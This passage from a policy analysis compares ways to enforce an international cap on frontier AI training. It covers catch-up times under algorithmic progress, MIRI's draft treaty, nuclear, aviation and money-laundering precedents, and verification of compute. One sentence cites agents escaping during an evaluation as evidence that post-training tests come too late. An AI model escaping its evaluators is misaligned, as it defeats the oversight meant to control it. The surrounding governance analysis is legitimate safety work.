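halving time × log₂(leader's compute ÷ project's compute)

The halving time is how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a given level to fall by half. A project with 10 percent of the leader's compute must wait about 3.3 halvings, and one with 1 percent about 6.6.

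Carlsmith's halving time of about 8 months comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimated it from more than 200 tests of language models released between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the larger project needs about 27 months and the smaller one about 53. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar halving time, 9 months, for image recognition.

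More recent estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 tests to put 179 models on a common scale. They found that the compute needed for a given capability was falling about sixfold a year, which would shorten the two waits to about 15 and 31 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's best guess as tenfold a year. The highest of these estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Peter Barnett works. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. The lowest figure, twofold a year, is the bottom of a range cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

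| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Source of the estimate | Catch-up with 10% of the leader's compute | Catch-up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 40 months | 80 months |
| 2.8-fold (halving every 8 months) | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 27 months | 53 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 15 months | 31 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 12 months | 24 months |
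| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 7 months | 13 months |

The table assumes that the project's compute stays fixed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a rate at which a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year as the year before. If that rate held and the project spent the same amount each year, the 27 months would fall to about 21.

None of these rates is well established. The sixfold figure rests on only three families of models, all from Meta's LLaMA series. Two imply a four- or fivefold yearly gain and the third implies twentyfold. With statistical error, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's author gives an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold for the tenfold guess. The rates are hard to estimate partly because developers seldom publish how much compute they use, especially for the extra training that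 follows the main run. A model can also be trained to do well on tests without becoming equally good at real work, which would make progress look faster than it is.

It is also unclear whether a small project would benefit from new methods as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. For small training runs, it could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the gain it could explain came from two changes that help more as runs get larger: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. A small project might therefore catch up more slowly than the table suggests. But the paper's experiments used at most about 10^18 operations. A hold-out with 1 percent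 of the compute for a 10^26 run would have 10^24, a million times more, so the results are weak evidence about a project that large.

Unlike a leader, a small project can train its model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities using about 3 percent of the training compute. If paused developers continued to sell access to their best models, a hold-out could distill them, which would help it catch up with the leaders but not overtake them.

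### Would a pause slow these gains?

All the estimates come from years when developers were spending more and more on AI. Carlsmith expects progress to slow in a pause if fewer people work on better methods and have less compute for experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' results give this some support, since they suggest that much of the measured progress came from using more compute rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. A rule that held compute down would remove that source of progress.

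*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements in training methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute their inventors needed. Half would have been possible even if nobody could use more than eight advanced chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow this research dramatically.

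The two findings are compatible because Barnett counts improvements without showing how much each one contributed, while Gundlach and colleagues find that a few account for most of the gain. A cap that allowed half of all new ideas might still block most of the progress, or it might let through the next important idea. AI systems that could do research might also speed up progress despite a pause. The catch-up times could therefore be too short or too long, and an authority would be unwise to rely on the longer ones.

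Faster progress also means the threshold has to fall. To keep the same capability out of reach, the authority would have to cut the limit from 10^26 operations to 10^25 after 27 months at the 2024 rate, or after 15 months at the sixfold rate. A project that now needs thirty thousand chips for a little over three months would then need three thousand, and after another cut of the same size, three hundred. Inspectors would have many more buildings to find, and more states and companies would be able to break the rule. Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were ever enough.

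### What different rules require

The example rule is in effect a training cap. Other rules aimed at the same danger would need quite different authorities.

Incident reporting is the easiest rule to enforce. It requires a developer to tell a regulator when something goes seriously wrong, and employees, customers or victims can reveal failures that the developer hides. Reports are still useful if they arrive a few days late or if some countries don't take part. Hiding an incident usually spares the developer embarrassment or a lawsuit, so an ordinary fine may be enough to deter it.

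Security standards are meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. An auditor can take several months to check compliance, but has to find any weakness before a thief does. One badly guarded copy of a dangerous model is also enough to defeat the rule. But at first only the few companies that hold such models need to comply, and they already have a commercial reason to protect them.

To enforce testing before release, an authority needs access to the finished model and the power to delay its launch. Developers have more reason to resist this rule, since they may lose customers if a launch is delayed by a few months. Testing after training also comes too late for some dangers, as the escape of OpenAI's agents during an evaluation showed. A cap on training needs a stronger authority at the start, but it may need less enforcement in the long run because there is no dangerous model to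 guard.

The cap itself requires the authority to know where large groups of chips are and to stop a run within weeks. Inspections may be enough for governments that accept the danger, but others may need heavy pressure, and Barnett thinks that in extreme cases other states might have to use military force. He says the leaders of those states might be unwilling, but expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be worried enough to act against others. That is plausible when the offender is a small state, but much less reassuring when the offender has nuclear weapons.

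A ban on research into more capable AI would be the hardest to enforce, because the work needs little equipment and its results are easy to copy. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. Few people can currently advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret programme. But researchers could move to countries that refused to cooperate, and governments would be reluctant to open classified laboratories to foreign inspectors.

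Whether a training cap also needs a research ban depends on how long the cap has to last. Barnett believes any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. Carlsmith thinks controls on compute could hold for at least a few years if the threshold tightened over time. Either could be right, depending on how quickly a hold-out could catch up. The authority would have more than four years if the largest hold-out had 1 percent of the leader's compute and progress continued at the 2024 rate, but only one year if the hold-out had 10 percent and progress were tenfold a year. Keeping hold-outs small therefore partly substitutes for policing research, which is why controlling the chip supply matters so much.

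The requirements below are rough judgements. They assume that the rule applies internationally and that the most capable models still need large data centres for training.

| Rule | Monitoring | Speed | Coverage | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Company records, whistleblowers and reports from victims | Days or weeks after an incident | Useful even if many states stay out | Ordinary fines |
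| Security standards | Regular audits and trial break-ins | Months, but before a theft | Everyone who holds a dangerous model | Fines, or loss of a licence or customers |
| Tests before release | Access to the finished model | Before launch | Every developer able to release a comparable model | Power to delay or forbid a release |
| Training cap | Location and use of large groups of chips | Weeks, or days for the largest data centres | Every state or company with enough chips, a group that grows as methods improve | Power to stop a run, and heavy pressure on governments that reject the rule |
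| Research ban | Researchers, small experiments, publications and secret state programmes | Before a result spreads | Almost every country with skilled researchers | Criminal penalties at home, and heavy pressure or force against other states |

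## What would a central international agency do?

Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that shows in detail how an international agency might enforce a training cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which the researchers think might take decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, and they describe its numbers as best guesses.

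### Limits on training

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, one hundredth of the example rule's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval, and smaller runs would not. Developers could use at most 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. Many existing models are freely available, so nobody could stop people from using them, but this limit could still prevent large improvements to them.

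Some developers had already passed the proposed limit when the draft appeared. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave room for improvements in training methods.

Before starting a training run that needed approval, a developer would have to show the agency its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to check that the code used only methods on an approved list, then approve the run in writing. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

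These inspectors would have an easier job than the reviewers under the example rule. The inspectors would have to decide whether a fairly small run used familiar methods, while a reviewer of a safety case for a run of 10^26 operations would have to judge whether a new and more capable system was safe.

### Finding and watching the chips

The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common data-centre chip, to be in a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running efficiently, these chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

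Governments would have 120 days to find these groups of chips and bring them into declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a shared building and use them remotely. After that, governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

Small groups of chips would be very difficult to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The draft's threshold is well below the size they are confident could be detected from outside. To find small groups, the agency would depend on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and the honesty of the host government.

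The agency could station inspectors and install cameras at each declared site, and measure its power use, heat and network traffic. Operators might have to declare what their chips were computing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to check. If the agency could not tell whether chips were obeying the rules, the operator would have to switch them off. The agency would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

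### Restricting research

Better methods would eventually make a fixed cap ineffective, so the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions cover research on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run over many small sites. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

The agency would decide which work to monitor and which to ban, and each government would punish offenders in its own country. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in member countries, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that only hundreds are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.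 A few of them working on a new approach with ordinary computers could escape notice.

Scher and colleagues admit that tracking researchers and monitoring computing are powers an authoritarian government could misuse. They argue that racing is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a reasonable argument for accepting some surveillance, but it does not show that each of these powers is needed. The research controls are the hardest to enforce and add the most surveillance of individuals.

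### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would run the coalition, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would set detailed standards and coordinate inspections. The Council would appoint the Director-General who leads this body, and could dismiss them. In an emergency, the Director-General could act alone to change the training limits, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

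Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but they would have no vote, so the two Council members could rewrite the treaty for everyone else.

The vetoes held by the United States and China would strengthen enforcement at one stage and weaken it at another. Either country's inspectors could prevent a training run by refusing to approve it. Either government could also prevent a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, because such inspections need the Council's consensus. If the Council agreed, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The United States and China have the most capacity to cheat, and they would be the only countries able to veto an inspection of themselves.

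The draft tries to compensate by having both governments run their own verification, using their intelligence services. The agency would have to give them all the information it received, unfiltered, which conflicts with the promise to protect whistleblowers. If a Chinese engineer told the agency about a secret data centre, the agency would have to protect the engineer's identity while also passing everything to Beijing. The treaty would need a clear exception before many people would risk reporting their own government.

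### Responding to a breach

A government accused of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council then found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

The draft also allows any member to take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, members would first try measures such as trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. They could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

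The Council would review each action, but a member could attack without its permission. An attacker on the Council could presumably also veto a finding that it had acted wrongly. The smallest group able to use military force would therefore be one state.

States that stayed out would face the same threat. MIRI's *Summary* would require members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others to enforce the ban on outsiders, though members would not have to enforce it on outsiders themselves. Members would also refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the equipment to make them. MIRI suggests banning imports of outsiders' AI services and warning researchers that they could be arrested for doing banned work abroad. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing centres, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost of monitoring. A country that wanted to leave would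 have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

MIRI concedes that better methods could eventually offset the coalition's advantage in compute, but expects this to take a state with few chips many years. On the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress, a project with 1 percent of the leader's compute would need only about a year to make up the difference.

The draft spreads the six functions as follows.

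| Function | Who would hold it |
|---|---|
| Setting the rule | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Monitoring | The technical body, national authorities, and American and Chinese intelligence services |
| Finding a breach | The Council, by consensus, though any member could act on its own judgement |
| Punishing | Member states, sometimes at the Council's request |
| Physically stopping | The host state or, if it refused, any other member |
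| Hearing appeals | The Council, with no independent court |

The design thus centralises rule-setting heavily and monitoring much less, and it leaves punishment and force to states. Scher and colleagues intended this because they wanted to centralise only what they thought had to be.

### A milder agency and a joint project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes an agency with less power. National regulators would decide whether a frontier run could start. The agency would help the regulators agree on standards, check that they applied those standards, and promote access to AI in countries that lacked it. It would try to make frontier development safe, whereas MIRI's agency would stop it.

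Belfield proposes that the agency start with shared tests and published company policies, then add remote monitoring and perhaps inspections of the largest data centres. Under a second agreement, chip-producing states would penalise countries that did not meet the agency's standards by refusing them advanced chips. He thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, partly because its members would fear Chinese espionage. Excluding China would make the agency easier to create, but would leave it without inspectors in one of the two countries that matter most.

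Belfield also explores a project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together. This would partly solve the problem of secrecy, because partners building a model together would not have to inspect one another from outside. But it would carry the same coup risk as any merger between regulator and developer, and governments left out would have good reason to fear it.

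The nearest nuclear precedent, the Baruch Plan, failed for a similar reason. The United States presented it to the United Nations after the Second World War. The plan would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for atomic energy and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss the plan. On one account it cites, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

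China would probably see an American-led AI project in much the same way. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by giving China an equal veto, but many other countries could object that the United States and China had locked in their own dominance.

### What earlier institutions suggest

Cihon and colleagues use the history of trade, health and environmental agreements to compare the benefits and drawbacks of centralisation. One benefit is political weight. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental governance had no comparable central body, and its treaties sometimes worked against one another. For example, from 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took decades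 to agree on a fix.

A single body can also be cheaper to join. Hundreds of environmental agreements require governments to pay for separate meetings, reports and staff, which makes it hard for poorer countries to take part in all of them.

The main drawback is delay. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26 percent tariff cut. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. These cases support MIRI's decision to begin with two governments, although the United States and China may disagree more deeply than the 19 countries did in 1947.

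Starting small also helps because strict rules discourage countries from joining. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval, but it later left anyway. MIRI's proposal keeps the rules strict by giving other countries no vote, but it then has to rely more on rewards and threats to get them to join.

A central body also gives lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization's difficulty reforming in the 1990s. They add that many bodies do not always prevent capture, because powerful companies and states can afford to send people to all of them. But many bodies are unlikely to fail at once, whereas under MIRI's draft a serious quarrel between the United States and China could leave the one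 agency without a budget, a Director-General or any challenge inspections.

Two other considerations could favour either side. When several bodies deal with the same issue, governments can choose the one that suits them. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the World Trade Organization, despite protests from developing countries. Campaigners against landmines also changed forum, and won a ban that way. Separate bodies may also become coordinated over time, as regional and bilateral trade treaties did before they merged into the World Trade Organization. That took decades, which is much too slow for a rule that may need a new threshold every year or two.

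Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of an institution's design matter more than how centralised it is, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than none. MIRI's draft is fairly well protected against delay, but much less against a breakdown between its two leaders.

### What the nuclear agency can do

MIRI and Belfield borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material to build any. They declare their material and facilities, and inspectors count what is there, seal containers and watch through cameras. The IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, and countries that have accepted an additional protocol, introduced in 1997, give it wider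 access to look for undeclared work.

The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises do not have to accept IAEA inspections, and they open only the sites they choose. The IAEA mostly monitors countries that have given up nuclear weapons. An AI agency's hardest task would be monitoring the leading powers themselves, and even a perfect IAEA record would be little evidence that it could do so.

If inspectors suspect a violation, the Director General reports it to a Board of 35 governments. The Board can find a country in non-compliance by majority vote, and no member has a veto. It then reports the country to the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw its own help and suspend a country's membership privileges, but it cannot impose sanctions or send troops. States make those decisions, and five of them can veto a Security Council resolution.

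Iraq showed the limits of checking only what a country declares. The IAEA had been inspecting Iraq's declared sites, but after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm, and it set up a special commission to oversee the work. In 1998, after Iraq obstructed the inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, yet a coalition led by the United States invaded later that month. Iraq turned out to have no such programme. Under MIRI's draft, too, one powerful state could attack on mistaken evidence, and the agency could do nothing to stop it.

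In North Korea, the agency found the problem in 1992, when its inspectors noticed that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. With the help of foreign intelligence, they identified two suspicious sites and asked for a special inspection, which North Korea refused. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance in 1993, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions until after the first nuclear test, in 2006. By then North Korea had left the NPT. The sanctions have not made it give up its weapons.

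Iran's case combines almost every kind of response. Its secret enrichment work became public in 2002, the Board found it in non-compliance in 2005, and UN sanctions followed in 2006. A cyberattack reportedly carried out by the United States and Israel destroyed many of its centrifuges in 2010. A 2015 deal lifted most sanctions in return for limits on the programme, but the United States left it in 2018 and Iran later exceeded the limits. On 12 June 2025, the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, although China and Russia voted against. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and American aircraft joined in nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. UN sanctions returned in September.

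In all three cases, governments decided how to respond to the agency's reports, and sometimes ignored them. Sanctions came about four years after Iran's programme was exposed and more than a decade after the findings in North Korea. Delays that long would also make a training cap ineffective, because the example run would take just over three months.

Belfield points out that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable, and Scher and colleagues note that the NPT generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low. The model could still be too weak for AI. The world has lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea for twenty years, but a weakest-link rule might not survive one comparable failure. A better lesson from the IAEA is that a majority can find a state in breach even when great powers object. MIRI's Council would lose this advantage, because the United States or China could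 block any finding against itself.

### Can rivals inspect without stealing?

MIRI's draft provides a concrete example of Carlsmith's problem of approval between rivals. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre could not take away storage devices, but they could remember a useful training method.

This might be tolerable under the draft, because monitored runs could use only approved methods and both countries would have stopped racing. Under the example rule, however, developers would still be competing to build more capable systems, and a safety case for a new model might have to explain the methods its developer most wanted to hide.

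Concerns about secrecy have blocked inspections before. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets. Hatz describes a study of nuclear safety cooperation that found countries need a high degree of trust to share the more complex technologies, because explaining them can expose sensitive information.

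Inspections might reveal less to rivals than the hosts fear, because rivals may already have the secrets. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its strict security, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had protection good enough to stop even organised cybercriminals reliably. But the risk of theft is unlikely to persuade governments to share their secrets, because a thief may get only part of what he wants, whereas an inspector would receive a complete explanation.

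A more promising answer is to let inspectors check a run without seeing how it works. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors outside a former missile factory could weigh large vehicles as they left, and X-ray some of them, but could not go inside. For data centres, Scher and colleagues draw on several technical studies, among them the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). The methods they list differ greatly in how much they would reveal:

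- Measurements of power, heat and network traffic can show that a large job is under way while revealing little about its content.
- Slow connections between chips can prevent large-scale training but still let people use finished models, at least with the methods of 2025.
- Remote cryptographic checks could test whether a chip was busy with an undeclared job without disclosing what it was computing.
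- Rerunning part of a declared job gives stronger evidence, but whoever does it needs the code and data.

Devices built into chips could eventually replace some inspection visits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions secure against a capable state would take two to five years to develop, with weaker ones available in months. They think that until then, inspectors would need continuous access to the sites or the chips would have to stay off. Military data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, but this would give a government that wanted to cheat a reason to call its data centre military.

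The first three methods could help enforce a cap because they can detect whether a large training run is taking place, but they can't establish whether a safety case is sound. Judging a safety case requires understanding the system, and the methods that protect secrets do so by keeping inspectors from understanding it. Better monitoring therefore makes a ban easier to enforce but does little to help enforce a rule that depends on expert approval.

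One way round this is to split the two jobs. A national regulator could review the safety case and keep the developer's secrets, while international inspectors counted operations and confirmed that no large run had started without approval. Belfield's agency would work roughly like this. Foreign governments would no longer need to see the code, but they would have to trust the regulator's judgement. A government racing its rivals might tell its regulator to accept a weak safety case.

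## Can states enforce a rule on one another?

Other governments could guard against a lenient regulator by auditing it and refusing to trade with its country if it failed. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) calls this jurisdictional certification. A small international body would inspect countries rather than companies, each country would police its own developers, and the members would use their own trade laws to punish a country that failed inspection.

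### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack describe a process that would begin with a group of states agreeing on minimum safety standards and founding an International AI Organization to maintain them. They suggest that a few major players might be enough to start it.

Each member would then write the standards into its own law. Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system that covers models, companies and data centres. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10^24 operations, and would have to describe the method, data and hardware to its national regulator beforehand. Companies that trained large models would also have to show good security and a record of following the rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to turn away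 unlicensed customers.

Next, the organization would audit each member to see whether it had passed the necessary laws and could reliably enforce them. A country that could not afford its own technical regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies, but it would still have to impose any penalties itself.

Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. This would make punishment the default, whereas governments usually have to make a political effort to punish a rule-breaker. But the arrangement could unravel quickly if one of the largest markets left, because other members might follow it rather than lose its trade.

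Under the example rule, an American developer planning a run of 10^26 operations would submit its safety case to an American regulator, so the developer's secrets would stay in the country. The international auditors would examine the regulator rather than the developer. They might ask whether it had enough qualified reviewers, whether it had ever rejected a safety case, and whether it could cut the power to an unapproved run. If the regulator failed, the other members would refuse American AI products until it improved.

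This threat would be far too slow to stop a run that takes a little over three months. It could only give the host government a lasting reason to stop such runs itself. The auditors would also find it hard to tell a good decision from a bad one without reading the safety cases, and certification is supposed to make that access unnecessary.

Secrecy could make even setting the standards difficult. If an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the compute threshold ought to fall, but explaining why would reveal to rivals that the method existed. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a stricter standard without giving its technical reasons, much as governments share intelligence with the IAEA without revealing their sources. They admit that other countries would find this less persuasive.

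### A treaty run by safety institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving more of the work to AI safety institutes. The institutes would set and revise the compute threshold. They or other public bodies would test models above the threshold during training, with access to the models' inner workings, and the institutes could ask developers for safety cases. If the institutes decided a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure its developer paused.

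Accredited private auditors could check each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues say it would be effective only if both the United States and China took part.

| Function | Jurisdictional certification | Safety-institute treaty |
|---|---|---|
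| Setting the rule | The international organization, working with national regulators | The institutes |
| Monitoring | National regulators, audited by the organization | The institutes, private auditors, cloud companies and possibly international inspectors |
| Finding a breach | National regulators judge companies, and the organization judges countries | The institutes judge whether a model is too risky |
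| Punishing | National regulators, and other members through trade bans | Member states |
| Physically stopping | The host state | The host state |
| Hearing appeals | National courts for companies, and possibly the World Trade Organization for trade bans | No body named |

Trager and colleagues think the trade bans would probably be lawful, because trade law allows measures necessary to protect life, health or national security. But the World Trade Organization's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since the end of 2019, so a country that challenged a ban would have trouble getting a final ruling.

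Scholefield and colleagues say the institutes would have authority to pause development, but their detailed provisions leave enforcement to governments and don't settle how the institutes would reach a joint decision. If every institute had to approve a run before it could continue, any one of them could hold back any developer in the world. If only the developer's home institute decided, other countries would again have to trust a single regulator. The second arrangement is more likely for sensitive tests, because institutes may get the access and security clearance they need only for models developed in their own country.

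The existing network is far from either. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member. At the launch in November 2024, the members promised to work together on research, testing, guidance and wider participation (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation.

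The network finished its first best-practice guide around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes advice for outside evaluators on choosing tests, keeping records and making results comparable. The advice would help institutes accept one another's findings, but it gives none of them the power to order a pause.

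Test results are hard to compare. Jackson reports that when members jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, they found that minor differences in method could affect the results. A government that disliked a pause order could easily blame the test. For another joint exercise, on whether models follow safety rules in different languages, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists participants from nine of the ten members but none from the United States, where companies build most of the leading models.

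Even perfectly consistent tests would not be enough to approve a run. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The institutes could therefore find evidence of danger but not confidently rule it out.

### How aviation regulators discipline one another

Trager and colleagues based much of their design on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each government oversees its airlines, and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, so enforcement falls to national authorities. The most important is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also assesses foreign regulators and can restrict a country's airlines if its regulator falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have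 related rules.

In May 2021, for example, the FAA lowered Mexico's aviation safety rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight codes. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the higher rating in September 2023. The Mexican airlines lost business for more than two years because of their regulator's failings, which gave them a strong reason to lobby for a better regulator.

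Countries accept the audits because their airlines want access to large markets and because they can get help fixing the problems auditors find. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

A single country can also act quickly. In October 2015, a Russian airliner crashed after taking off from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt. Britain suspended flights there four days later, without needing a vote at ICAO. One state can therefore impose a ban alone, and no other country can veto it, but the ban closes only that state's own market.

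Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried many thousands of times more passengers. ICAO's audits cannot explain most of this improvement, because they began only in the 1990s and aircraft had become much safer by then. Airlines also have a commercial reason to be careful, because they lose customers when their planes crash. An AI developer may have less reason to be careful if most of the people it endangers are not its customers.

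### The money-laundering grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, deals with a problem closer to that of AI havens. A country can attract business by asking few questions about where money comes from, while other countries suffer the resulting crime. The FATF publishes 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and experts from other countries check each government's laws and results. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list" and agree to a plan to fix them. The worst go on a blacklist, and the FATF asks its members to take measures against them.

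Much of the harm from the grey list, which carries no fine, comes from banks and investors, who expect extra checks and risks when they deal with a listed country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. In a $100 billion economy, that means $7.6 billion less foreign money coming in, though the loss of income would be smaller.

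The estimate is uncertain because countries often go on the list when they have other problems that would also deter investors. It is also based on data from emerging and developing economies, so it is weak evidence of how listing would affect a rich country.

Trager and colleagues report that 36 percent of countries complied with the recommendations in 2012 and 76 percent in 2022. They add that money laundering is hard to measure, so it is hard to know whether the better laws have reduced it. Similarly, an AI organization could count the countries that had adopted the example rule long before it knew whether their regulators were rejecting weak safety cases.

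The FATF's experience suggests that an AI organization might not have to wait for governments to impose trade bans. If it published a list of countries with poor oversight, insurers, lenders and customers might avoid developers there.

### The ozone trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. From 1990 its members banned imports of CFCs from countries that had not joined. They later banned exports of CFCs to those countries and imports from them of goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and its customers. Developing countries that joined got ten extra years to comply and money from a shared fund to convert their factories.

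Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. The protocol's ban on trade with non-members helped, but so did the fact that chemical companies had developed substitutes and a small number of them made most of the world's CFCs. AI developers have no substitute for a frontier training run that would give them the same advantage.

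The Protocol's members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Certification would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because a customs officer who inspects a car cannot tell whether its designers used an AI model from an uncertified country. Members could more easily ban direct sales of the model, which would still cost its developer most of the revenue from their markets.

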